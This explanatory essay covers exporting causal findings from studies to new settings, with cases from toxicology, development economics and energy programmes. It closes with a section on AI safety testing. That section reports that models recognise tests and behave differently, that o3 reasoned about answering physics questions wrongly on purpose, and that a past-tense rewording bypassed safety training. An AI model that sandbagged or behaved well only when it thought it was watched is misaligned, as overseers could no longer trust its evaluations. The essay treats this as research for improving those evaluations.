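Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson, who study medical evidence, argue that mechanisms are a weak basis for exporting causal claims because our knowledge of them is often incomplete and they can behave unexpectedly. Aflatoxin is an example of incomplete knowledge. Researchers have examined how animals process it in thousands of studies over 60 years, and Eaton, Williams and Coulombe (2025) count about ten pathways in *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1*. If the mechanism in rats is still unsettled after so much work, a user with a few months and a theory of change is unlikely to have the whole mechanism. Reiss adds that scientists often accept that one thing causes another long before they understand how.

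In social settings, a policy can also change the mechanism itself. Steel discusses a Malaysian village, studied by the anthropologist James Scott, where an irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. But the second crop required a quick harvest, so landowners began renting machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. Wages fell, and landowners had less reason to provide the feasts and bonuses they had used to secure workers. Comparing this village with another before the project would have shown how farming worked there at the time, but not how the project would change it.

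Despite these objections, mechanisms are useful, though more reliable for ruling out an export than for justifying one. Someone who has traced only part of a mechanism can still discover a break in it, and if that mechanism is the treatment's only route to the outcome, one break is enough to show that the treatment will fail. Showing that it will succeed is harder, because it requires establishing that every stage works and that no unknown route cancels the effect.

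### Whether statistical methods fall into the circle

Khosrowi argues that the usual econometric methods of export also face the extrapolator's circle. These methods adjust for differences in effect modifiers, such as age or teacher quality, between the study and the target. He points out that two populations can differ in how common the modifiers are, how strongly each modifier changes the effect, and which variables affect which. Adjustment deals only with the first of these differences.

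In his model, the effect of a unit of treatment is

b + g × W

where b is the part of the effect that does not depend on the modifier, W is the level of the modifier, and g is how much each unit of W changes the effect. Suppose the treatment is schooling, W is the amount of extra tutoring that pupils receive, b is 2 and g is 1. If W is 4 in the study and 2 in the target, the effect is 6 in the study, and adjustment predicts 4 in the target. But suppose that in the target other pupils mock those who need tutoring, so that g is −1 there. The true effect is then 2 − 2 = 0.

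His argument has three premises. Adjustment works only if the populations match at the second and third levels. A user needs evidence that they match, since otherwise the export is unjustified. And evidence good enough to show this would also reveal the effect in the target, making the original study redundant. For example, to measure g in the target, researchers would have to vary both schooling and tutoring there, which would also measure the effect of schooling.

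The first premise follows from the algebra and the second is reasonable, but the third is too strong. Someone can know that X affects Z and Z affects Y in the target without knowing the size of X's effect on Y, which they can still estimate from the study. Users can also have indirect reasons to think that g is similar, such as knowledge of how a drug acts. The reasoning is circular only if users cannot learn g without varying the treatment in the target, which is more often the case for social programmes than for drugs.

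### Whether process tracing escapes it

Khosrowi doubts that using comparative process tracing to check the second and third levels will help much with policy, and distinguishes two tasks. In attributive extrapolation, the suspected cause and effect have both already occurred in the target, and the user wants to know whether one produced the other. For example, people had already eaten aflatoxin and developed liver cancer. In predictive extrapolation, nobody in the target has received the treatment yet, and the user wants to know what it will do.

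He illustrates the second task with free insecticide-treated bed nets. The nets reduce malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and people in some places have used them for fishing instead. Suppose a trial in one country shows that free nets work, and a second country, where nobody has a net, is considering them. The second country's records can't show whether people who receive nets hang them, or whether people who sleep under them get less malaria.

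The argument again assumes that policy users usually face the predictive task and that econometricians prefer quantitative records to other evidence about the target. It also assumes that records from a target where nobody has had the treatment contain no evidence of the mechanism, and that introducing the treatment there to obtain such evidence would reveal its effect and make the study unnecessary.

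The second premise is sound, and a serious problem for anyone who relies on records alone. The first has exceptions. If shops in the second country already sell nets, researchers could visit buyers and see how they use them. Khosrowi answers that evidence from similar past experience needs assumptions that are just as hard to support. Here the main assumption would be that people treat a free net as they would one they had bought, which is open to doubt.

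The third premise describes a habit that researchers could change, and Khosrowi recommends that they do. They could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, interview villagers and consult people who know the area. Villagers may be overconfident or may give the answer that gets them a free net, so he suggests using several sources and asking people about their neighbours as well as themselves. Interviews could reveal that people would rather fish with the nets, but the trial remains useful because interviews can't show how much malaria the nets prevent.

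The fourth premise fails when researchers observe only part of the mechanism. Suppose that 90 per cent of households in the trial hung their nets, and that a hung net lowered the risk of malaria by 20 percentage points, so the programme lowered it by 18 points on average. Researchers give nets to a few hundred households in the second country, return a month later and find that 40 per cent have hung them. If a hung net protects people equally well in both places, the programme will lower the risk there by 0.40 × 20 = 8 points. Researchers need data from both the visits and the trial to calculate this effect.

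Khosrowi's case is therefore strongest against exporting a trial result using only statistics already collected in the target setting. He accepts in a note that process tracing can escape the circle "in many, but perhaps not in all cases".

### What counts as success

In *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi 2021), he replaces the circle with a matter of degree, which he calls the extrapolator's bind. Evidence about the target can make a study almost redundant without making it entirely so. He proposes that an extrapolation succeeds if it meets four conditions, each to a degree that depends on the context:

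- **Informativeness:** it answers the question that the user asked.
- **Justification:** the evidence supports the answer well enough.
- **Accuracy:** the answer turns out to be close enough to the truth.
- **Relevance:** the study still makes enough difference to the answer, or to how confident the user can be in it.

We can check how relevant the bed net trial is by asking how the prediction for the second country would change if the trial's result had been different. If the trial had found that a hung net makes no difference, the prediction would have been 0 instead of 8 points, so the trial is highly relevant. If researchers had already followed thousands of households in the second country for a year and measured malaria directly, hardly anyone would change the estimate because of a trial elsewhere.

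The conditions conflict, since a more precise answer needs more evidence about the target, which leaves less for the study to contribute. Khosrowi thinks this should worry organisations that build libraries of trial results for others to use, because careful users may need to learn so much about their own setting that the library adds little.

It is odd to call an accurate and well-supported prediction a failure because the study contributed little to it. A ministry that learns the effect of nets from its own records has what it needs. Khosrowi would reply that the ministry has succeeded at something other than extrapolation. The relevance condition is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for another distant trial than to the ministry.

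### Starting from the target

Reiss objects to the whole approach because asking whether a result is externally valid encourages people to establish a claim about a study population first and only then ask whether it holds where they need it. He traces this habit to the belief that randomised experiments are reliable in themselves. But confounding can still arise after random assignment, so a trial's reliability also depends on background knowledge about the case.

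Reiss compares exporting a study's conclusion with investigating the target directly. Let q be the probability that the conclusion is true of the study population, r the probability that it carries over to the target, and p the probability that the best direct investigation would give to a claim about the target. Reiss says that exporting is worthwhile only if r × q is greater than p. If r is 0.85 and p is 0.70, q has to be more than about 0.82 to make up for the uncertainty that exporting adds.

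This calculation understates the case for exporting, since a claim can be true of the target even if it is false of the study population. Suppose q is 0.80, which gives r × q = 0.68 and seems to favour direct investigation. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that the claim holds in the target when it fails in the study population, the total is 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.74, which favours exporting. A user who can obtain both kinds of evidence does not have to choose between them.

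His alternative starts with a hypothesis about the target, such as that vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, causes liver cancer in humans. Researchers ask what they should observe if it is true, such as more cancer among exposed workers. They then look for evidence against other explanations. For example, when lung cancer deaths rose, some people suspected that the rise only reflected changes in how doctors diagnosed the disease. A 1955 study found that diagnostic errors could explain the rise only if they were about ten times as large for men as for women, which was hard to believe. Confidence in the hypothesis depends on how many serious rival explanations the researchers have ruled out.

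A study of another population can help support a causal claim about the target in several ways. Animal experiments raised the suspicion that vinyl chloride causes cancer before there was any human evidence. They also showed which cancer to look for, because exposed mice and rats developed angiosarcoma of the liver, an extremely rare tumour. Doctors later found the same tumour in exposed people. Its rarity made other explanations implausible, so nobody had to show that mice were a good model of humans.

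Reiss also counts positive animal tests as direct support for a hypothesis about humans. He relies on a finding by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) that every known human carcinogen adequately tested in animals caused cancer in at least one species. This finding alone doesn't make a positive test informative, because chemicals that don't cause cancer in humans may test positive just as often. Suppose that 20 of 100 chemicals cause cancer in humans and that all 20 test positive in some animal. If half of the other 80 also test positive, a positive result raises the probability that a chemical causes cancer in humans from 20 per cent to 20/60, or 33 per cent. If all 80 do, the probability stays at 20 per cent. Interpreting a positive test therefore also requires knowing how often animal tests give false alarms, which is itself a question about how well animal results export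 to humans.

The main advantage of starting from the target is that users are less likely to neglect good local evidence just because it did not come from a trial. The World Bank's planners, for example, might have given more weight to what the Bank already knew about poverty in Bangladesh. The main drawback is that the method does little to help estimate the size of an effect. It also works best when the cause has already acted in the target and left evidence behind, as in all of Reiss's cancer examples. A programme that nobody there has tried has left no such evidence.

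Defenders of export can also reply that they need not start with the study. Cartwright's effectiveness argument uses the trial to support one of its three premises, and Reiss concedes that animal evidence can sometimes help justify a conclusion about humans. Under IARC's rules, a chemical with inadequate human evidence can still count as probably carcinogenic if it clearly causes cancer in animals and there is strong evidence that the mechanism also operates in humans. This rule is very close to comparative process tracing, although Reiss found that IARC has rarely upgraded a chemical because of animal evidence.

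In practice, the two approaches may lead to much the same work. A ministry that starts with the hypothesis that free nets will reduce malaria in its own villages would test the local mosquitoes and check whether people hang the nets, as it would if it were carefully exporting a trial's result. It would still need the trial to estimate how much malaria a hung net prevents.

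## How well exported results have matched what happened

A ministry that exports the bed net result will seldom learn how accurate its prediction was, because checking it would take a second trial in its own country, and people usually export a result to avoid running one. The best evidence on accuracy comes from programmes tested in many places, where researchers can use the results from some places to predict the results in others.

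### How much effects vary between studies

*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) measures how much effects vary among development programmes of the same kind, such as bed nets, school meals or small loans. It uses evaluations collected by an organisation that the economist Eva Vivalt founded. According to *Generalisability*, a chapter in a guide to trial design, she reviewed 635 papers on 20 kinds of programme. Someone who used one study to predict whether a similar study elsewhere would find a positive or a negative effect would be right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The predicted size would typically be wrong by about 249 per cent, or about 10 points if the average effect is 4 points. An earlier presentation, Vivalt (2019), gives somewhat better figures, 67 per cent for the sign and 215 per cent for the size.

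Suppose that true effects follow a bell curve across places, with an average of 4 points, and that a user always predicts a positive effect. The user will be right about 67 per cent of the time if the standard deviation is 9 points, and about 91 per cent of the time if it is 3 points.

The figures are medians, and predictions were much more accurate for some programmes. Vivalt could predict the sign at least 90 per cent of the time for the effect of bed nets on malaria, of conditional cash transfers on school enrolment, and of text message reminders on attendance. For small loans and financial literacy training, the predictions were only slightly better than a coin toss for most outcomes.

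These results test simple induction, in which the user knows the kind of programme and the outcome but not why effects vary. They do not show that other studies are useless. The abstract of a 2014 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Everyone in development economics should read this paper* (2014), reports that the pooled result of the other studies predicted a study's result with a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.7, but with a very low R-squared. This means that when the pooled effect was 10 points larger, the study's own effect was 6 or 7 points larger on average, but individual results varied widely around that average.

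### The same contract under two employers

Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even among studies of similar size. Governments may choose different programmes or work in harder places, so this comparison cannot show that the implementer caused the difference. A trial in Kenya could isolate the implementer's effect because the researchers randomly assigned who ran the programme.

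Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, studied 192 state primary schools between June 2010 and October 2011. In 64 schools, World Vision, an international charity, managed the hiring of an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract. In another 64, the Kenyan government did so on the same contract terms, and the last 64 got no extra teacher. Earlier small-scale trials of such contracts had produced good results at low cost. The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, which agrees with those trials. The government's teachers had an effect indistinguishable from zero.

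The teachers differed little. Bold and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to politics and administration, though they describe this explanation as more tentative than the effects. In October 2010 the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them, which they got the following year. A contract that depends on good performance motivates teachers only if they believe it might end, and the dispute seems to have weakened that belief among the government's teachers in the trial. Those teachers also waited longer for their pay.

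The usual estimators assume that the treatment is the same in the study and the target, and that assumption failed here even though the written contracts were identical. Weighting the pupils by age or earlier scores could not have corrected the prediction, because the schools came from the same population.

The trial also found that the best version of the programme differed between the two employers. The charity achieved its largest gains where each school's committee chose the teacher, while the government did best where officials chose. A ministry that copied the charity's most successful hiring method would have missed the one that worked best for the government. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the overall gap between the employers, because some versions ran in only four schools per employer.

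The main result also has a weakness. Before the programme began, pupils in the government's schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations above those in the comparison schools, while the charity's pupils scored 0.04 above. Bold and colleagues attributed this imbalance to chance and adjusted for it, but they acknowledge that the estimate for the government depends on that adjustment. They also note that governments have successfully scaled up some charity programmes, including deworming.

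### Who agrees to be studied

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) shows that even ten large trials that agree reasonably well can mislead. The trials tested a programme from Opower, a company that works with American electricity suppliers. Opower posts reports to households that compare their energy use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013, the programme had been tested in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households.

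Allcott used the first ten sites, with 508,000 households, to predict the average saving at the next 101. Although he had detailed household records and adjusted for differences between the early and later customers, the predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. That error is between a fifth and a third of the programme's savings, which press reports put at around 2 per cent. In a national programme it would amount to electricity worth $560 million to $920 million. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, points out that the error was about ten times the standard error of the estimated effect, so the usual confidence interval would have been far too narrow to reflect it.

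The assumption that failed was equal effects, which requires similar people to respond equally in the study and the target. Allcott traces the failure to three ways in which sites entered the programme:

- Suppliers started with customers who used a lot of energy, who respond more, and expanded to others later.
- Suppliers in richer and more environmentalist areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers also responded more.
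- Suppliers owned by investors tended to join late, and their customers responded less, perhaps because they paid less attention to what their supplier sent them.

It makes sense for suppliers to start where a programme will do most good, but adding more volunteers does not make a sample representative. Allcott doubts that even 111 trials are enough for an unbiased national prediction. The suppliers that had joined by then were still richer and more environmentalist than average, which suggests that the programme would save less elsewhere. Investor-owned suppliers were also overrepresented, which suggests that it would save more. Allcott could estimate the net effect of these known differences, but he also found signs of selection on unrecorded characteristics.

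Site selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. An organisation keen to test new ideas may already run several good programmes, which leaves less for another one to improve.

In medicine, the selection can be part of the trial's rules. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The results were good, and the operation became almost twice as common. Allcott cites a 1998 study by Wennberg and colleagues, who found that significantly more patients died at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been the better choice for some patients at those hospitals, so the selection may have changed which treatment was best, as well as the size of the difference.

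Allcott found that, for Opower, trial results exported from other sites were biased but still more informative than a non-experimental estimate from the site itself. This is evidence against suppliers relying on their own records instead of distant trials.

### How much adjustment helps

Allcott's household records did not remove the error, but other researchers have had more success. Vivalt looked at study characteristics, such as who ran the programme and where. For each programme and outcome, Vivalt chose the one characteristic that best explained why results differed, and calculated how much real variation was left:

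| Programme and outcome | Studies | Variance between studies | Variance left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers, school enrolment | 36 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| Cash transfers, labour force participation | 10 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |
| Deworming, weight | 9 | 0.3587 | 0.1153 |
| Deworming, weight for height | 5 | 0.0189 | 0.0053 |

The two large improvements are somewhat suspect. With only five or nine studies and several characteristics to choose from, one characteristic is likely to fit well by chance. A chance fit is less likely for the pair with 36 studies, where the adjustment removed only about a fifth of the variance. It is also easier to explain known results than to predict a new one.

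A user can test part of the equal effects assumption before exporting a result. Munger describes a method that Joseph Hotz, Guido Imbens and Julie Mortimer proposed in 2005 for predicting how well job training will work at a new site. They assume that among people with the same measured characteristics, the site makes no difference to outcomes, with or without training. If so, untrained people with the same work history should earn the same at both sites. Researchers can check this wherever they have records of untrained people. A mismatch shows that the sites differ in some way the records don't capture. A match is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether trained people would have the same outcomes at both sites, since one site might have better teachers.

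The method also assumes that "training" means the same thing everywhere, or at least that the mix of courses people receive is unrelated to how they would respond. That assumption can easily fail, as the Kenyan contracts show. Hotz and colleagues also drop from the comparison any kinds of trainee that appear at only one site.

*Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (2022) applies a similar check to non-experimental estimates. Its method compares several of these estimates with trial results for the same groups of patients, rejects the ones that disagree with the trial, and uses the rest for patients the trial left out. The method's guarantee holds only if at least one estimate is right both for the trial patients and for those left out, and agreement with the trial does not prove that.

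The most encouraging result comes from a study of family size by Rajeev Dehejia, Cristian Pop-Eleches and Cyrus Samii, which Munger summarises. It relies on a natural experiment. Chance determines whether a couple's first two children are the same sex, and this affects whether they have a third. The researchers measured this effect in 166 combinations of country and census year, using data on 12 million people. They then predicted the effect in one place from the effects in others, adjusting for differences between people and between countries. Predictions based on more than about 50 country-years were generally unbiased.

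Unbiased predictions can still be far from the truth in any one country. If a method predicts 5 points in two countries where the true effects are 1 and 9, its average error is zero, but it is off by 4 points in each. Dehejia and colleagues found that this variation between places was much larger than the other errors in their predictions, and that bigger samples did not reduce it. Their test therefore supports predictions of the average effect across many countries more than predictions for a single country.

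Adjustment worked better here than for Opower for three reasons. Nobody decides which countries will have families with two boys, so no place could opt into the experiment in expectation of a large effect. No organisation had to deliver the treatment. And with dozens of countries, researchers can learn how a country-level characteristic changes the effect, which is hardly possible with ten sites that all joined early. Social programmes usually lack all three advantages. Even the family study covers only countries whose census records are in one archive, and the missing countries may differ.

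According to EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of political scientists, related work found that, under some strong assumptions, a prediction from other places can be at least as accurate as a new experiment in the target setting. This can happen because a small local experiment has a large random error, and a prediction from dozens of large studies may be closer to the true effect.

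### When noise looks like a difference

Two estimates will differ by chance even if the true effect is the same in both places. In the 1980s, American officials asked about 200 job training centres to take part in randomised trials, and 16 agreed. Allcott reports that the sites had 270 people each on average. If training raised employment by exactly 5 percentage points at all 16 sites, half the people at each site got it, and about half of everyone found work, the estimates would typically run from about −6 to +16 points. Someone might then look for reasons why training failed at the site with the lowest estimate, even though it worked equally well at every site.

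The same noise can hide real differences. James Heckman and Jeffrey Smith could not reject the hypothesis that the effect was identical at every site, but with so few people per site, they could have missed substantial differences.

To separate the two, Vivalt treats each result as the sum of a true local effect and a chance error. If τ² is the variance of the true effects and σ² is the variance of the chance errors, the share of variation that is real is

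I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

In Vivalt's data, chance accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation, so noise is a poor explanation for the low accuracy of the predictions. But I², the share of variation not due to chance, depends partly on the size of the studies, so it does not measure how large the real differences are. If true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and each study has a standard error of 3 points, I² is 50 per cent. If larger studies cut the standard error to 1 point, I² rises to 90 per cent, although the true effects vary just as much. For cash transfers and school enrolment, I² is 96 per cent, yet this is one of the few pairs of intervention and outcome for which she could nearly always predict the sign of the effect.

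Counting significant results is a worse guide. In the 2014 draft, quoted on a forum in *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, a positive and significant result had a 61 per cent chance of being followed by an insignificant one. This doesn't necessarily mean that the programme failed in the later setting. The figure would also be 61 per cent if the programme worked equally well everywhere and each study had only a 39 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

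Repeating an experiment as closely as possible gives some idea of how much disagreement to expect even without a change of setting. EGAP cites a project that repeated 100 psychology experiments in this way. Only 47 per cent of the original effects fell inside the 95 per cent confidence interval of the repeat. Because the original estimates also have chance error, fewer than 95 per cent should fall inside even when both studies measure the same effect. The expected share is about 83 per cent if the studies are the same size, and about 62 per cent if the original's standard error is twice the repeat's. The observed 47 per cent is still low, but the shortfall is smaller than a comparison with 95 per cent suggests.

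Part of the remaining gap may come from which results get published. *Generalisability* quotes a comparison by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos of nudges, which are small changes such as a reworded letter. Nudges in academic journal studies raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials by two American government teams. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of this difference to journals favouring striking results, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. The main failure was therefore in the first premise of the export rather than in the change of setting, since the published studies overstated the nudges' effects where researchers tested them.

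### When agreement proves too little

Chiu and Dahabreh (2026), in *Comparing randomized trials*, set out formally when one trial should agree with another. They start from what they call trial engagement effects, which are the ways taking part in a trial can affect people apart from any effect of being assigned the treatment. For example, staff may monitor patients more closely or give them advice.

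Each person therefore has an outcome Y(s, a) for each combination of trial conditions s and treatment a. The effect of the treatment under the conditions of trial s is Y(s, 1) − Y(s, 0), and it can depend on s. Suppose that two towns have identical populations. In town A, staff phone all participants every week to ask how they are, which also reminds them to take their pills, and the drug raises recovery by 20 points. In town B, nobody phones, many people forget their pills, and the drug raises recovery by 10 points. Exporting the result from A to B gives 20 points, which correctly predicts what the drug would do in B with weekly phone calls. The two trials' results therefore differ even though every condition for transport holds.

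For the trials to agree, one of three further conditions is enough:

1. Taking part has no effect of its own in either trial.
2. It has the same effect in both trials, as when both teams phone their patients.
3. Its effects differ between the trials, but within each trial it changes outcomes by the same amount with and without the treatment, so it drops out when one subtracts.

A successful check can mislead when both trials include something that ordinary care lacks. If staff phone patients in both towns, both trials will show an effect of 20 points and the exported result will match. But a doctor who prescribes the drug without the phone calls should expect 10. Agreement between two trials is evidence about what a third trial would find, which may differ from what happens outside trials.

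A match on average can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a user predicts an effect of 10 points for the young and 30 for the old, when the true effect is 20 for both. In a target where half the people are old, the predicted and true averages are both 20, so the method passes. In a target where 80 per cent are old, the predicted average is 26, but the true average is still 20. Chiu and Dahabreh therefore regard agreement among people with the same characteristics as the more natural test. They add that researchers usually compare averages because estimates for small groups are unstable. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they leave the problem of people who drop out or do not take their treatment to later work.

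Agreement among many studies does not establish that a result will hold elsewhere if the studies share the same gaps. Munger's example is research on whether contact between groups reduces prejudice. A review of more than 500 studies found strong effects that hardly varied with context. A later review kept only 27 randomised field studies and found weaker effects that varied more. None of the studies measured the effect of contact between races on people over 25, so their agreement was not evidence about most adults.

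### How findings age

People apply a study's results after the study has ended, so the target setting is always later than the study. Munger calls this aspect of external validity "temporal validity" and argues that findings become less valid as the world changes.

Results from an unusual year may not hold in later ones. Munger cites Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry, who identified several prominent papers with data from a single year of above-average rain, which inflated the effects. Suppose a farming programme adds 12 per cent to incomes in wet years and 4 per cent in dry ones. A trial in a wet year would find 12 per cent, but if three years in ten are wet, the long-run average is 6.4 per cent. Researchers can correct this kind of error with old weather records if they consider rain and know how much it changes the effect.

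A harder problem arises when something new appears in the target setting. Governments that censored the press could largely control which events people saw until enough people had internet access and phones with cameras. No earlier study included a society full of smartphones, so the existing data had no overlap with such a society and could not be reweighted to match it. Munger concludes that purely statistical methods can never guarantee a prediction about the future, and that users need theory to judge which old cases a new one resembles.

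This seems logically right, but it matters only when the new thing changes the effect in question. Smartphones, for example, have changed protest but not what aflatoxin does to the liver. Munger accepts that the rate of decay varies between subjects and that other errors are more pressing for most questions in social science. He is mainly concerned with research on online behaviour, where the platforms can change before a study is published. He does not estimate how quickly findings in any field decay, but he describes how data scientists estimate decay in their own models, by training a model on old data and recording how its accuracy falls on newer data.

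Applying that test to social programmes would require care, because effects can shrink over time for other reasons. The savings from Opower's reports were smaller at later sites. Allcott's explanation is that the suppliers and customers who joined later already differed from the earlier ones when they joined, but someone who plotted the savings by date might have concluded that the finding was going out of date.

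## Carrying evidence about AI safety from tests to deployment

AI companies test their models before release and use the results to predict what the models will do once the public has them. These predictions are often causal claims. For example, a company may claim that a safeguard, such as extra training, makes a language model do fewer harmful things. A government may want to know whether access to the model would help people with no scientific training do laboratory biology.

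### A safeguard in tests and in deployment

In a test of a safeguard, each unit is one run of the model, which is a single conversation or task. The study population is the runs that the testers start, with their prompts and tools and one version of the model. The target is the runs that customers start after release.

Tests can differ from deployment in many ways. Testers often choose prompts that are likely to make the model fail, while most customers ask for ordinary things. A test may use multiple-choice questions, although customers want full answers, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between these formats. Models that act as agents, for instance by editing files or sending network requests, may work with simplified copies of files and networks in a test but with real ones in deployment. The *International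 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that nobody can anticipate every use. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Another difference is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, correct or not, that someone is testing it. If a safeguard works better when the model recognises a test, recognition is an effect modifier. The following figures are invented:

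| | Harmful acts without the safeguard | Harmful acts with it | Share of test runs | Share of deployment runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model recognises a test | 2% | 0.1% | 80% | 2% |
| Model does not | 4% | 3.5% | 20% | 98% |
| **Average in tests** | **2.4%** | **0.78%** | | |
| **Average in deployment** | **3.96%** | **3.43%** | | |

The 2 per cent in deployment are runs in which the model mistakes a real customer for a tester. The safeguard cuts harmful acts by 68 per cent in tests but only 13 per cent in deployment. A company that applied the 68 per cent figure to deployment would expect about 1.3 per cent of runs to be harmful, but the true figure is 3.4 per cent.

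This reweighting is correct only if tests and deployment do not differ in any other way that changes the safeguard's effect. In selection-diagram terms, recognition must be S-admissible. Among runs that the model does not recognise as tests, the safeguard must work equally well for testers and customers, so any relevant difference in prompts or tools needs its own adjustment.

Recognition may instead be only a sign of something else, as language skill was in the New York example. Suppose that 80 per cent of harmful requests are crude and 20 per cent are subtle, both in tests and in deployment. The safeguard works well on crude requests and badly on subtle ones, whether or not the model recognises a test. If the model recognises all the crude requests as tests and none of the subtle ones, the testers will see the same rates as in the table. But the safeguard will cut harm by 68 per cent in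 deployment as well as in tests, so the figure of 13 per cent will be wrong. To find out whether recognition itself affects how well the safeguard works, researchers have to change whether the model recognises a test while keeping the request the same.

A safeguard can also change how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that some extra training does nothing except raise the share of tests that the model recognises from 50 to 90 per cent. If the model acts harmfully in 2 per cent of the tests it recognises and 4 per cent of the others, the overall rate of harm in tests falls from 3 to 2.2 per cent. The training appears to prevent over a quarter of harmful acts, but it prevents none in deployment if the model mistakes deployment for a test no more often than before.

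### How often models recognise tests

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed a fresh copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete runs by the same model, from both tests and real use, and asked whether each was a test. The copy labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of runs as tests in every category of conventional test, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from customers who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

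One of those categories came from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, published with OpenAI in September 2025. The study used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts, to teach models not to take covert actions. On tests like these, comparing covert actions before and after such training mostly measures its effect in runs that a model can identify as tests.

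Reweighting test runs to match deployment does little to help when a model recognises most of them as tests, because the tests then hardly overlap with deployment. Suppose a model recognises 98.9 per cent of 1,000 test runs and takes the other 11 to be real. If it takes roughly 95 per cent of deployment runs to be real, those 11 test runs must represent all of them, and the effective sample size is about 12. If it recognises every test run, reweighting is impossible because no test runs can represent that 95 per cent.

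A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In the two groups of tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs contained a statement that the model was undergoing such a test, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Broader reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or scoring the model appeared in 62 to 76 per cent of those runs and 0.12 per cent of real conversations. Anyone who reweights by recognition has to choose one of these measures and use it throughout.

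*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark developed with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, measures how well 12 models from several companies distinguish tests from real conversations. It scores each model by its AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones.

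These scores depend on which real conversations are used for comparison. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Every model that judged the conversations rated those with Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use. The conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

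Companies report some of their own measurements in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

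Models' written responses are an incomplete record of whether they recognise a test. Heidari and colleagues checked whether a simple formula applied to the internal activity of six openly available models could separate test prompts from real ones. At the best point in each model, the formula achieved an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to a set of honesty tests contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the strength of this internal signal barely predicted which responses contained one.

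This matters for anyone who sorts runs by what the model writes. In the invented case, suppose the model mentions the test in only a quarter of the runs where it recognises one. Runs with no mention then make up 80 per cent of the total, and in three-quarters of them the model has recognised the test without saying so. The rate of harmful acts across all runs with no mention falls from 2.5 to 0.95 per cent. A company that treated these runs as a sample of deployment would predict a cut of 62 per cent instead of the correct 13 per cent.

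### Whether recognition changes behaviour

These figures matter for exporting a result only if recognition changes behaviour. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from the Apollo and OpenAI study in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would be penalised, and that it should therefore answer incorrectly. But the paper also cites a run in which o3 considered underperforming and then gave an honest answer, so reasoning about a test does not always change the result.

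Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, changed what they told the model while keeping the request the same. They gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open models, with different introductions:

| Introduction to the request | Average share of requests the models complied with |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

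Telling the models about a grader made them safer on average, as the invented case assumes, but telling them that the situation was real made them slightly safer still. Nayan and colleagues describe test scores as an optimistic upper bound on how safely a model will behave in deployment, but these averages don't support that as a general rule. A cautious user would not assume in advance whether test scores overstate or understate safety.

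The effect also varied widely between models. One complied with 30 percentage points more requests when the researchers described the situation as hypothetical, but only 21 of 140 combinations of model and introduction showed a statistically significant change. When the researchers gave the models identical harmless prompts twice, the results hardly changed, so random variation in the test equipment cannot explain the larger shifts. A weakness of the experiment is that telling a model the situation is real may make it more careful by raising the stakes, even if it would not otherwise have suspected a test. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

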